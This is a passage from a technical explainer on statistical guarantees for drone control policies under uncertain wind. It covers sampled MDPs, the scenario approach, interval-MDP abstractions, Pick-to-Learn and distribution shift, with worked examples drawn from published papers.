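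An operator may instead want to know how often flights succeed overall. Even if every flight fails on the days that don't pass, a flight on a random day succeeds with probability at least 0.906 × 0.9, or about 0.815. The same calculation gives a lower bound of about 0.69 for each of the stronger winds.

These estimates are low because they count every day that meets the requirement as 0.9, even if the true value is 0.99, and every day that just misses it as 0. If the average matters, it makes more sense to average the 5,000 success probabilities that Storm has already computed. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true average is then at most 0.03 below the sample average, again with 99.99% confidence.

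The bound does not cover the remaining days, which could be as many as 9.4%. To find out how badly the drone does on them, an engineer could look at the individual results or repeat the count with a lower requirement, such as 0.5.

The operator may not have to fly on those days. If the weather is known before take-off, Storm can check that day's model in the morning, and the drone can stay on the ground if no policy reaches 0.9. Every flight then has a success probability of at least 0.9 in its model. In that case, the daily check makes each flight safe, and the 90.6% describes how often the drone is available.

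### What counts as a sampled day

The theorems require independent draws from the distribution that the claim is about. A random number generator provides these easily, but the claim is then about the distribution programmed into it. Suppose engineers fit a distribution to 100 days of wind records and draw 5,000 days from it. The resulting bound can hold with 99.99% confidence for the fitted distribution, but it does not account for error in the fit. Drawing five million days would not reduce that error, because the fit would still be based on 100 days of records.

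Using the recorded days avoids this problem but limits the sample, since 5,000 daily records take almost 14 years to collect. Neighbouring days also tend to have similar weather, so they are not independent. In an extreme case where weather came in spells of five identical days, 100 recorded days would contain only 20 independent samples. If all 100 days passed, the bound at 90% confidence would be 0.891, instead of the 0.977 that 100 independent samples would give. Picking days far apart in the records makes them closer to independent but leaves fewer of them. Even a good sample of past days describes future ones only if the climate and the flying area stay the same.

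Each sample must also be a complete model. Storm needs exact values for all 900 parameters, but a weather record contains only measurements, such as wind speeds at a few stations. Someone has to convert these into the probability, for each zone, that a gust moves this drone by one cell. If the conversion understates the danger of gusts, days that should fail will pass the check, and the statistics will not reveal the error. Schnitzer and colleagues developed a method for when the drone has to learn each sampled model from a limited number of flights.

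### Knowing the weather before take-off

Storm computes the best policy for each sampled day using that day's exact parameter values. The guarantee therefore applies to a drone that has these values before take-off and adapts its policy to them. Badings and colleagues state this assumption, and Badings adds in his thesis that whether it is appropriate depends on the context.

The assumption is reasonable for a single wind strength that stays constant all day, because the operator can measure it. It is much harder to justify for the valley, where some of the parameters are probabilities that the weather will change during the flight. Instruments can show that it is sunny now, but not whether the chance of a storm in the next time step is 0.01 or 0.05. The operator would have to rely on a forecast, and a policy computed from a wrong forecast may do worse than the best policy for the actual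 day.

For example, suppose the drone can fly through either of two streets. Each day, one street is safe and the drone always crashes in the other, and each street is the safe one on half of all days. Every sampled day passes, because on every day some policy succeeds with certainty. With 5,000 samples, the lower bound on the satisfaction probability is above 0.99 at 99.99% confidence. A drone that knows which street is safe that day will always arrive, but one that doesn't know has to guess, and it crashes on half of its flights.

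## What can be promised for one policy in conditions that were never sampled?

The method of Badings and colleagues covers drones that know the day's conditions before they choose a policy. The drone that must guess between two streets needs a different kind of guarantee, because its operator has to fix the policy before the conditions are known.

If one policy is good enough on 90% of days, then at least 90% of days have a policy that is good enough, but the reverse does not follow.

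For a fixed policy π and a promised success probability J, the quantity to bound is the violation risk:

r(π, J) = P{ u : π succeeds with probability less than J in the model with parameters u }.

A drone that always takes the left street has a violation risk of 0.5 for any promised success probability above zero. If it instead tosses a coin each time to choose a street, it succeeds with probability 0.5 every day, so its violation risk is 0 for promised probabilities up to 0.5 and 1 for anything higher.

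Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, measured how much this matters for a version of the valley drone. They sampled 200 days, and the best policy for each day had a success probability of at least 0.301 on that day. On new days, the success probability of the best policy for the day was below 0.301 in only 0.3% of cases. But when they used a policy computed for one day on another, its success probability was below 0.301 in 75% of cases.

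### Why one policy for several known days is hard to find

Suppose first that the engineer knows every set of conditions the drone could face. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) introduced a model for this case, made up of several MDPs with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities. One of them applies for the whole mission, and the same policy has to work whichever one it is. The paper's example is a medical treatment for two groups of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart in advance.

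Finding a policy with a required success probability in both of two known environments is NP-hard, even if the mission never returns to an earlier state. Ordinary value iteration can choose the best action one state at a time. With two environments, an action may raise the chance of success on calm days and lower it on windy ones, and whether to choose it depends on how the policy performs on each kind of day in the other states.

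The best policy may also need memory. Suppose the drone can hover at the fork between the two streets and observe gusts. When the left street is safe, two thirds of the gusts come from the left, and when the right street is safe, only one third do. If the drone takes the street on the side most gusts came from, it picks the safe one with probability 0.88 after 11 gusts and 0.94 after 21. Waiting longer brings this probability arbitrarily close to 1, but it never reaches 1.

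*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same distinction with a pack of cards. If one card is missing, a player who keeps drawing and replacing cards will eventually see all the others and know which one it is, but if one card is duplicated, the player can only become more and more confident about which. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of environments, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether some policy gets arbitrarily close to certain success in all of them. They also prove that if the number of environments can grow, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and so probably harder than any problem in NP.

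The memory a policy needs can also grow quickly. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) constructs problems with 2n environments, and a number of states roughly proportional to n, in which every policy that is certain to succeed needs at least 2ⁿ memory states. With 40 environments, that is more than a million.

If the engineer knows how likely each environment is, the policy can aim for the best average instead of the best worst case. *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (Bordais and Raskin, 2026) proves that the best worst-case value equals the lowest value that the best average can take as the likelihoods vary. In the example without gusts, if the left street is known to be safe with probability b, the best policy succeeds with probability b or 1−b, whichever is larger. This is lowest at b = 0.5, where it equals the 0.5 that the coin toss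 achieves on every day.

All these results assume a complete list of environments. The weather on a new day will almost never match a sampled day exactly, so a policy that works on all the sampled days still needs a guarantee for new ones.

### Fitting one policy to 200 sampled days

Rickard and colleagues developed a method that provides such a guarantee for a single policy, as long as the engineer knows each sampled model exactly. The method starts with a policy that chooses actions at random and finds the sampled day on which that policy does worst. It then adjusts the action probabilities slightly to improve the result on that day, and repeats both steps with the new policy.

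The table compares the result with two alternatives for the valley drone when no wind direction is favoured. The bounds have 99.999% confidence.

| Policy | Promised success probability | Risk bound | Measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for each day, weather known | 0.301 | 0.056 | 0.003 |
| One policy from a merged interval MDP | 0.065 | 1 | 0.015 |
| One policy fitted to the 200 days | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.077 |

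The merged interval MDP takes the lowest and highest value of each transition probability over all 200 days. Like any interval MDP, it treats the wind in each cell as independent, which is why its guarantee is low.

The fitted policy does three times as well as that, though it took almost 24 hours to compute. Not knowing the weather lowers the guarantee from 0.301 to 0.195. The risk bound also rises, from 0.056 to 0.245, because the same 200 days determine both the policy and its guarantee. The scenario approach counts how many samples would change the solution if removed. Removing a day changes the per-day guarantee only if it is the worst day, but removing any of many days could change the fitted policy, so the bound has to allow for the policy suiting those days better than others.

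The engineer could remove this penalty by fixing the policy and then drawing 200 new days. Those days would determine only the lowest result, so the risk bound would again be 0.056. The promised value would be that lowest result, which could be below 0.195.

### Separate days for training and verification

Schnitzer and colleagues use this split in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. They also drop the assumption that the engineer knows the sampled models. The drone only collects trajectories, which are records of flights, in each environment. The method has five steps:

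1. Sample a number of environments and divide them into a training set and a verification set.
2. Compute a policy from trajectories in the training environments, then fix it.
3. In each verification environment, learn an interval MDP from trajectories.
4. Compute the policy's robust value in each of these interval MDPs. This gives a lower bound on its true success probability in that environment.
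5. Promise the lowest of these bounds, and use a theorem to bound the violation risk.

Any method can produce the policy in step 2, because the proof relies only on the verification set. Schnitzer and colleagues tried two methods. The first learns an interval MDP for each training environment and merges their probability ranges. If the drift probability is between 0.05 and 0.10 on one day and between 0.12 and 0.20 on another, the merged range is 0.05 to 0.20. The second uses reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, aiming for good performance in the worst training environment.

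The theorem applies to bad policies as well as good ones. In a benchmark with a ground vehicle that communicates over unreliable channels, the policy obtained from the merged ranges had a guaranteed value of 0.7767, and the one from reinforcement learning had a guaranteed value of 0.0002. Both had the same risk bound.

If the engineer goes back to step 2 after a disappointing result, the revised policy also needs new verification days, because it is partly fitted to the old ones.

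### Allowing a few of the learned bounds to be wrong

The final bound has to cover two sources of error. The verification days may have been unusually calm, and the interval MDP for a particular day may not contain the true model.

Let α be the permitted probability that one day's interval MDP is wrong. In the experiments, α is 0.0001 and there are 300 verification days, so the probability that at least one of the 300 interval MDPs is wrong can be as high as 3%. This exceeds the permitted total error of 1%, so a proof that needs all 300 to be correct could not give a guarantee at that error level.

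Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow up to m of the N bounds to be wrong, without knowing which. The promise is the lowest of all N bounds, so it cannot be higher than the true success probability on any day whose bound is correct. At most m of the sampled days can therefore fall below the promise. That is the same situation as discarding the m worst days, for which the scenario approach already has a formula. The risk bound ε is the solution of

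δ − P(more than m bounds are wrong) = Σ C(N,i) · ε^i · (1−ε)^(N−i), with the sum running from i = 0 to m.

The left-hand side is the part of the permitted error δ that remains for an unlucky choice of days. The probability on that side comes from a binomial distribution in which each bound is wrong with probability α. For N = 300, α = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Wrong bounds allowed, m | Probability of more than m | Error left for the choice of days | Risk bound ε |
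|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | none | no guarantee |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0096 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 0.000004 | 0.0100 | 0.028 |
| 3 | below 0.0000001 | 0.0100 | 0.033 |

Allowing one wrong bound gives the smallest ε here. If the engineer knew all 300 success probabilities exactly, ε would be 0.015, so learning the models adds less than 0.01 to the risk bound. The published figure of 0.027, close to the value for m = 2, is valid but slightly more cautious than the theorem requires.

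Another way to stay within the 1% is to require higher confidence in each interval MDP. With α = 0.00001, all 300 bounds are correct with probability 0.997, and m = 0 gives ε = 0.016. The ranges become slightly wider, which slightly lowers the guaranteed value.

### What the drone experiment found

The drone in the experiment crosses a three-dimensional grid with obstacles. Its model has 4,096 states and 15 parameters. Each position along the x-axis has its own parameter, which determines how likely the drone is to drift there. In light wind the drone can safely take a short route between the obstacles, but a robust policy may send it on a detour through more open space.

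The team sampled 300 training and 300 verification environments and simulated up to a million trajectories in each. The better of the two policies had a promised success probability of 0.7100. Its true success probability in the worst verification environment, which was not given to the program, was 0.7110. Using learned models therefore barely reduced the drone's performance.

With 99% confidence, this policy succeeds with probability at least 0.71 on at least 97.3% of days. Even on those days, up to 29% of flights could fail.

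To test the risk bound, the team sampled 1,000 new environments. They also calculated what happens when the engineer discards the 5 or 10 worst verification results, which strengthens the promise but also raises the risk. The last column shows the average risk expected if the learned bounds were exact.

| Results discarded | Risk bound | Measured risk | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.027 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
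| 5 | 0.052 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.057 | 0.037 |

The averages follow from the fact that a new day is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of 301 days. It is therefore worse than all 300 verification days with probability 1/301, or about 0.003. The bound of 0.027 is about eight times as high because it has to hold for 99% of possible verification sets, including unusually calm ones. Most of the gap therefore comes from requiring 99% confidence with a sample of 300 days, and better flight data would not close it.

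Whether discarding results is worthwhile depends on how much the promise rises. The published tables give the drone's new risks but not its new promises, so readers cannot tell from them whether discarding is worthwhile.

### A million flights in the same weather

Schnitzer and colleagues describe sampling an environment as taking the drone outside on a new day, or simulating this. With a million trajectories per environment, only simulation is practical, because a million one-minute flights would take almost two years and the weather would have to stay the same throughout. In the simulator, 10,000 trajectories took about 1.5 seconds, but the resulting promise applies only to the simulated drone.

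The theorem does not require a million flights. Fewer flights leave ε unchanged, but they widen the ranges and so lower the promised value. The experiment already narrowed the ranges by pooling the counts of transitions that share a probability, and a later method by Schnitzer and colleagues, which projects the ranges onto the parameters, could narrow them further.

Using statistical model checking on each verification day, instead of learning an interval MDP, saves more flights. If 750 of 1,000 flights succeed, the lower bound for that day is about 0.70, with the same α of 0.0001. The theorem also applies to this kind of bound, and 250 such days would give a risk bound of about 0.026.

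*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier et al., 2026) develops this approach for policies that have to perform many different tasks. Its introductory example uses 250 sampled tasks with 1,000 runs each. For a real drone, that would mean about 17 hours of one-minute flights on each of 250 days, which a small fleet could manage in principle. However, at a success probability of 0.75, about 60,000 of those flights would fail, and some would crash.

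### Preparing several policies and choosing between them

A single policy has to be cautious in all weather. In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) instead prepare a small portfolio of policies, then use trial flights to find the one that suits the current conditions.

A portfolio of policies is judged by its regret. In a given environment, regret is the success probability of the best possible policy minus that of the best policy in the portfolio. The regret of the whole portfolio is the largest such difference over all environments. For example, suppose an actuator has an unknown slip p between 0 and 1, and calibrating it to a value c gives a success probability of 1 − (p−c)². The single setting c = 0.5 has a regret of up to 0.25. With the three settings 0, 0.5 and 1, the nearest one is always within 0.25 of p, so the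 regret is at most 0.0625.

In the drone version, a wall is between the start and the landing pad. The drone can fly through a low gap, where sideways wind is the main danger, or take a longer route over the top, where it may suddenly lose height. At each step, the probability of a sideways push is between 0 and 0.25, and the probability of a drop is between 0 and 0.20. The program divides this range of conditions into 100 cells and computes the best policy for the conditions at the middle of each cell. It then tests every policy in every cell, groups policies that do well in the same conditions, and keeps one from each group.

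The table gives the largest regret among 1,000 randomly chosen conditions, averaged over three runs. The unit is landing probability, with a small deduction for late landings.

| Policies in the portfolio | 98 states | 358 states | 1,813 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.091 | 0.126 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

On the largest grid, a second policy removes most of the regret, probably because the main choice is between the low route and the high route.

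These figures are estimates with no proven bound, because conditions outside the 1,000 could be worse. Engelen and colleagues show that certifying a portfolio's regret exactly is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial inequality holds for all real numbers.

The figures also assume that a policy has already been chosen. To choose one, the program keeps a confidence interval for each policy's average result and repeatedly tries the policy with the highest upper limit. It stops when no other policy can be noticeably better than the current best. In a test with a simulated data centre, about half of the runs had identified the best of ten policies after 10,000 trials. The other runs chose policies that were nearly as good, and choosing the wrong policy also made little difference in the drone tests.

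Running thousands of trials in unchanging weather again requires a simulator, since real trials can end in a crash. In the two-street example, a portfolio of "always left" and "always right" has zero regret, but when only the right street is safe, a drone that tries the left one first learns this by crashing.

A guarantee for a drone that uses trial flights to choose a policy from a portfolio would have to include those flights. The portfolio and its selection rule together form a single policy with memory, and the theorem of Schnitzer and colleagues also covers policies with memory. An engineer could run the whole procedure on each verification day, count every crash, including those during trial flights, and bound the risk that a new day turns out worse than the verification days.

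## How is continuous flight turned into a finite model?

The drones in the models so far jump from one grid cell to another, but a real drone's position and speed vary continuously. Researchers call a finite model of such a system an abstraction. A proof about the abstraction applies to the continuous drone only if it accounts for what the grid leaves out, mainly the drone's position within its cell.

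Badings, Romao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions*, begin with a drone that flies along a line. In each time step, its speed v changes its position p, and a push u between −4 and 4 changes both. In still air:

p′ = p + v + 0.5u

v′ = v + u

Suppose a cell contains all positions and speeds from −1 to 1. If the drone starts at position 1 with speed 1 and does not push, it is at position 3 after two steps. If it starts in the opposite corner, at position −1 with speed −1, it ends up at −3. The probability of moving from this cell to a particular neighbour therefore has no single value, because it depends on the drone's exact position and speed within the cell, which the finite model does not record.

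Most methods compute everywhere the drone could go from any point in the cell and account for the spread of those destinations. The resulting errors grow with mission length.

### Defining an action by its destination

Badings and colleagues avoid these errors by giving each action a target point, normally the centre of a cell. The controller measures the drone's exact position and speed and calculates the pushes that would take it to that point in still air. From position 1 and speed 1, a push of −2.5 followed by one of 1.5 brings the drone to rest at 0. From the opposite corner, 2.5 followed by −1.5 does the same. Wind then moves the drone off target, but the size and direction of this error do not depend on where in the cell the drone started, so each action has a single probability of leading to each next cell.

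In general, the drone's state x (its positions and speeds) changes according to

x′ = Ax + Bu + q + w,

where A and B are known matrices, q is a known disturbance and w is random noise such as wind. If the controller chooses u so that Ax + Bu + q equals the target d, the new state is simply d + w. A single push cannot set both position and speed, which is why the model of this drone takes two time steps at once.

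An action is available in a cell only if the permitted pushes are strong enough to reach the action's target from every point in the cell. From the cell described above, the drone can come to rest only at targets within 1.5 of the centre. If all cells are two units wide, the only such target is the centre of the same cell. Halving the sides of the cells raises the number of resting targets to five. A finer grid makes more actions available but also makes the model larger.

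Since the model includes only some of what the drone can do, a good policy in the model also works for the continuous drone, but the drone may have good policies that the model lacks. The team's program reports a mission as unsatisfiable if even the upper bound on its success probability is too low. This result rules out only the policies that the chosen grid allows, and a finer grid might allow a good one.

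### From wind samples to a controller

The full method has six steps:

1. Divide the state space into cells whose edges line up with the goal and the obstacles. Everything outside the grid becomes one extra state that counts as failure.
2. List the actions available in each cell.
3. Collect N samples of the noise from recorded flights or a simulator. For each action, add the samples to the target point and count how many land in each cell.
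4. Turn the counts into probability ranges, which gives an interval MDP.
5. Use PRISM to find the policy with the highest robust value.
6. In flight, find the drone's cell, look up the action, and compute the push from the exact position and speed.

If the robust value is too low but the upper bound is high enough, the program collects more samples and repeats steps 3 to 5. It uses the same N samples for every action because the noise has the same distribution everywhere.

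The ranges in step 4 come from the scenario approach, which uses the Clopper–Pearson interval with the permitted error divided by N. This division again makes the result more cautious than necessary. If 800 of 3,200 samples land in a cell, the range at 99% confidence is 0.22 to 0.29, compared with 0.23 to 0.27 for Clopper–Pearson.

The main theorem states that, with confidence 1−δ, the controller succeeds on the continuous drone with probability at least equal to the robust value. Here δ is the permitted error for one range, γ, times the number of actions and the number of states. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

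- The dynamics are linear, and A, B and q are known exactly. This includes the drone's mass.
- The pushes can steer every position and speed, if necessary over several steps.
- The controller can measure the state exactly.
- The noise may have any distribution, even an unknown one, but the distribution must not change and each step's noise must be independent of the others, although real gusts often last longer than one step.

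The model also checks the drone's position only at the end of each move, so a flight counts as safe even if the drone clips the corner of an obstacle between two checks.

### The same drone in low and high turbulence

For the main drone experiment, Badings and colleagues used three copies of the line model, one for each direction, so the state has three positions and three speeds. The drone has 64 time steps, or 32 double steps, to reach a goal region without entering an obstacle. The noise comes from the Dryden gust model, a standard description of turbulence.

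The grid had 25,515 cells, with an average of 48 actions available in each. The interval MDPs had between 9 and 24 million transitions. Building and solving one took about 80 seconds with 25 noise samples and 13 minutes with 12,800.

The computed policy takes a short, narrow path between the obstacles in low turbulence and a longer path with more room in high turbulence. The drone, the grid and the available actions are the same in both cases, so the change of route comes entirely from the noise samples.

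### Promising more than the drone delivers

To test whether the ranges were useful, the team also built an ordinary MDP for the high-turbulence case, with the same cells and actions but with each transition probability set to the observed share of samples. They simulated 10,000 flights with each model's policy and repeated the experiment ten times. The ordinary MDP predicted a much higher success probability than its policy achieved. The interval MDP's lower bound held at every sample size and reached the required 0.75 with 3,200 samples.

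Point estimates can make a route look safer than it is. Suppose a move has a 0.1 chance of hitting an obstacle. More than a quarter of the time, 25 samples will include at most one hit. With one hit, the estimated risk is 0.04, and a route with ten such moves appears to succeed with probability 0.66, when the true probability is 0.35. Selecting the best route makes this worse, because the solver tends to pick moves whose risk happens to be underestimated.

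With the same 25 samples, the interval method allows a risk of up to 0.36 per move, so the route's guaranteed success probability is only 0.01, which is correct but too low to be useful. With 3,200 samples and 320 hits, the guarantee rises to about 0.26.

A docking spacecraft test in the same paper, with noise at ten times the usual level, shows the same pattern. The particle method, from the SReachTools toolbox, also plans with sampled noise but does not account for sampling error.

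| Method | Promised success probability | Success rate in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Interval MDP, 25 samples | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Interval MDP, 100 samples | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Interval MDP, 400 samples | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Interval MDP, 1,600 samples | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Particle method | 0.40 | 0.19 |

The particle method also fixes all its commands in advance, so the spacecraft cannot react to disturbances. This helps explain the low success rate, but not why the method predicted a rate twice as high.

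### Confidence in one range and in the whole model

The theorem does not guarantee the drone's 0.75, a weakness that does not show up in the simulations. The team set γ to 0.01, so each range is correct with 99% confidence. For the whole model, the theorem then bounds the error probability by δ = 0.01 × 25,515 × 25,516, or about 6.5 million, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. On a regular grid many of the ranges are identical, which reduces δ, but at least one range remains for each of the 25,515 actions, so δ is still at least 255.

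The experiment comes from an earlier version of the work, *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Badings, Abate and colleagues, 2021), which proved confidence only for individual transitions. For the theorem to give 95% confidence in the whole drone model, γ would have to be about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. With 3,200 samples, a γ this small would widen a typical range by about 60% and so lower the guarantee.

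In a newer test, where one satellite approaches another, the team did choose γ to give 95% confidence overall. The guaranteed probability of success was 0.56, and the simulated probability was 0.74.

The model can also miss rare gusts, because the team assumes that a cell has probability zero if no sample lands in it. With 3,200 samples and γ = 0.01, the paper's formula would allow such a cell a probability of up to 0.4%. If the cell contained an obstacle and the drone took this risk on all 32 moves, it would crash on about 12% of flights, while the model would show no risk.

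### When the drone's mass is uncertain

The method so far also needs the drone's exact mass, because the same force accelerates a heavier drone less. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) extend it in *Probabilities Are Not Enough* to a drone whose mass is only known to be between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. How likely each value is remains unknown, so they look for a policy that works for every mass in that range.

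The controller computes its pushes as if the drone's mass were 1 kg. In the paper's model, a push of 4 lasting one time unit moves a resting drone 2 units if its mass is 1 kg, 2.67 units if it is 0.75 kg, and 1.6 units if it is 1.25 kg. Because the true mass is uncertain, each noise sample gives a box of possible end states instead of a single point.

The program uses the fraction of these boxes entirely inside a cell as the lower end of the cell's probability range, and the fraction that at least touch the cell as the upper end. If 12,000 of 20,000 boxes are inside and 17,000 touch it, the range is 0.60 to 0.85, plus a small margin for sampling error. More samples reduce this margin but cannot close the gap between 0.60 and 0.85. That gap comes from not knowing the drone's mass, so weighing the drone would narrow it.

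The theorem then guarantees the robust value for every mass in the range, with a stated confidence. Like any interval MDP, the model lets the mass change at every step, so the guaranteed value is lower than it would need to be for a constant mass.

To isolate the effect of mass, the team tested a drone that moved along a line with almost no noise and had to reach a given position within 12 steps without going too fast. They compared the new method with one that assumed a mass of exactly 1 kg. When the true mass was at the limit of the range, the fixed-mass method's guaranteed probability of success was too high for 6% of starting states. The new method's guarantees held for every starting state, even when the mass was somewhat beyond the limit.

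Larger boxes touch more cells, which adds transitions to the model. In a building heating test, treating radiator power as uncertain increased the number of transitions from 52 to 82 million and the computing time from five to eight minutes.

### Why twelve dimensions are too many

With ten divisions per dimension, a grid over three position coordinates has 1,000 cells. Adding three speeds raises this to a million. A more detailed drone model would also include three tilt angles and their rates of change, for a total of 10¹² cells. *Correct-by-Construction Control for Stochastic and Uncertain Dynamical Models via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) lists this exponential growth as one of two main open challenges.

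The satellite test, with six dimensions, was already close to the limit. Its grid had only five divisions in four of the dimensions, yet the interval MDP had 339 million transitions with 3,200 samples. With 20,000 samples it had 560 million, and the computer ran out of memory at 64 GB.

The team got around this by merging states with similar success probabilities. The program works backwards from the end of the mission. At each step, it sorts the next states into groups, for example one for each percentage point, and gives every state in a group the lowest probability in that group. This makes the guarantee slightly lower but keeps it valid. The largest single-step model then had about 63 million transitions, and the program could solve the case with 20,000 samples. However, the method needs a separate model for each step, so it works only for missions with a time limit.

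Some systems can also be split into parts. The building test had five rooms and ten dimensions, far too many for one grid. The team modelled each room separately and treated heat from neighbouring rooms as an unknown disturbance within fixed limits. The computation then grew in proportion to the number of rooms, whereas a single model of two rooms had run out of memory. A drone's flight would be harder to split by direction, because whether the drone hits an obstacle depends on all three coordinates together.

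### Dynamics that are not linear

The other open challenge in the 2023 survey is nonlinear dynamics. When the dynamics are linear, the set of states from which the drone can reach a target has flat sides and no dents, so it is easy to check whether a cell lies inside it. Nonlinear dynamics can give the set a more complicated shape.

Badings and colleagues propose replacing the nonlinear equations with linear ones in each cell and treating the difference as another disturbance within fixed limits. Air drag, for example, grows roughly with the square of the speed. In a cell with speeds from 4 to 6, the straight line 25 + 10(v−5) differs from v² by at most 1. With speeds from 4.5 to 5.5, the difference is at most 0.25. Smaller cells therefore reduce the error quickly, but covering the same range takes more of them, which makes the model larger again. At the time of the survey, the team was trying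 to use a neural network to choose cells that keep the error small with fewer of them.

### Certifying the policy instead of the model

An abstraction has to be right about thousands of probabilities, although the operator only needs to know one, the success probability of the policy that flies. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, use the abstraction only to design the policy. The guarantee comes from testing the policy against disturbance trajectories, each of which contains the noise for all 64 steps of a flight. The procedure is:

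1. Design a policy using one trajectory.
2. Simulate a flight under this policy for each trajectory not yet used in the design.
3. If any of these flights fail, add one of the failed trajectories to the design data and compute a new policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the policy succeeds on all the remaining trajectories.

No trajectories are set aside for a final test. Instead, the guarantee depends on how many the design needed. Let N be the number of trajectories apart from the first, and k the number added in step 3. With confidence 1−δ, a new flight succeeds with probability at least s, where s solves

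(δ/N) · Σ [ C(m,k) / C(N,k) ] · s^−(N−m) = 1, with the sum running from m = k to N−1.

For 50 trajectories and the paper's δ of 0.008, N is 49 and the formula gives:

| Trajectories added, k | Proven success probability, s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.56 |

With k = 7, the final policy succeeds on the other 42 trajectories. If the engineer had picked those 42 for testing before designing the policy, 42 successes would prove a success probability of at least 0.89. But the program looked at the results to choose which trajectories to leave out of the design, and the formula accounts for every way it could have chosen them.

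On the turbulence benchmark with 50 trajectories, the average success probability proved over 100 repetitions was just over 0.64 with Pick-to-Learn and 0.38 with the abstraction alone. The Pick-to-Learn result corresponds to about seven added trajectories.

Pick-to-Learn also found better policies when there were few trajectories. The abstraction in its design step can use a permitted error of 0.5 instead of 0.008, because the final guarantee does not depend on that error. This makes the ranges narrower and the policy less cautious.

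Fifty trajectories of 64 steps contain 3,200 noise values, the same number of samples Badings and colleagues used when they reported 0.75. The abstraction here gives a much lower 0.38, probably mostly because the confidence requirement is stricter. Paccagnan and colleagues required all the ranges to be correct at once with confidence 0.992, although they used the narrower Clopper–Pearson intervals. The drone also started from a different height.

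Some of Pick-to-Learn's advantage may come from testing whole flights. An engineer could design a policy with 25 of the trajectories and test it on the other 25. At the same confidence, this would prove a success probability of at least 0.82 if no test flight failed and at least 0.64 if three did. The paper does not make this comparison for the drone, but it does for another problem, predicting the region where an oscillating system will end up. There, Pick-to-Learn's typical region was about 11% smaller than the one obtained with a separate test set, with an equally strong guarantee.

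### What each proof covers

The two guarantees are not interchangeable, even when both concern the same drone.

| | Abstraction | Pick-to-Learn |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | every policy in the model, from every cell | the final policy, for the starting conditions in the data |
| Dynamics | linear and known, or with parameters in a known range | any that the engineer can simulate |
| Noise within a flight | independent from step to step | may be correlated |
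| What must be independent | individual noise samples | whole trajectories |

Like statistical model checking, Pick-to-Learn needs a new run for each new mission, whereas the abstraction can be used to compare starting points and routes without new data.

In return, Pick-to-Learn can certify policies that no interval MDP could describe. In another test, Paccagnan and colleagues used it for a neural network that steers two robots with nonlinear friction through a narrow gap. Its guarantee for the drone would also remain valid if gusts lasted several steps, even though the abstraction inside it assumes that they do not. That wrong assumption could lead to a worse policy, but the failed flights would lower the proven success probability.

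The 0.64 is an average over all the conditions from which the trajectories come, so it can hide days on which most flights fail.

Both methods still depend on the equations of motion. Every time Pick-to-Learn changes the policy, it has to work out how each recorded flight would have gone under the new policy, which requires a model or a simulator. If the simulator uses a mass of 1 kg and the real drone weighs 1.25 kg, all the simulated flights are wrong in the same way, and adding more trajectories does not correct the error.

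## What happens when conditions in service differ from those sampled?

Badings and colleagues proved that the valley drone can meet its requirement on at least 90.6% of days, assuming those days are drawn from the same distribution as their 5,000 samples. The guarantees for fixed policies and for whole flights depend on the same assumption.

The paper's own results show that a guarantee can fail when the wind in service differs from the wind sampled. An engineer who sampled days from a distribution in which all winds are equally likely, but flew the drone where wind towards the north was twice as likely as other wind, would promise a probability of at least 0.906 and get at most 0.832.

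### How the sample can miss the service conditions

Records may come from another season or site. Suppose they run from March to November, but the drone flies all year. The 0.906 then applies to three quarters of the days, and nothing is known about the rest, so the guaranteed share for the whole year is 0.75 × 0.906 ≈ 0.68.

Flight logs are also skewed because they include only the days on which pilots chose to fly. If pilots stayed on the ground on the windiest fifth of days, the guaranteed success rate for a drone that has to fly every day is only 0.8 × 0.906 ≈ 0.72. In service, a rescue team might call out its drone on 40% of days, mostly in bad weather. Conditions may cause failure on up to 9.4% of all days, and if the team calls out the drone on all of those days, it fails on 0.094/0.4 = 23.5% of the days it flies.

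Consecutive days cause a different problem because they resemble each other, so they provide fewer independent samples than there are days. If the weather came in spells of five identical days, as in the earlier example, the 300 verification days of Schnitzer and colleagues would provide only 60 independent samples, and the risk bound for exactly known success probabilities would rise from 0.015 to 0.074.

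Rare storms can be missing even from an independent sample. If a storm occurs on one day in 1,000, the probability that 300 sampled days contain none is 0.74. The theorems still hold in this case, because they always leave a small share of days uncovered. The guarantee fails if storms are more common in service than in the sampled distribution. Under the guarantee, a storm also counts as only one failed day, even if it brings down a whole fleet.

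### The total variation bound

The total variation distance measures the shift between the sampled distribution P and the distribution in service Q. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of days:

d = max over sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

When there are only a few kinds of day, d is half the sum of the absolute differences between each kind's share in the sampled distribution and its share in service. Suppose the sampled distribution has 70% calm, 25% breezy and 5% stormy days, while in service the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The differences are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, so d = 0.10.

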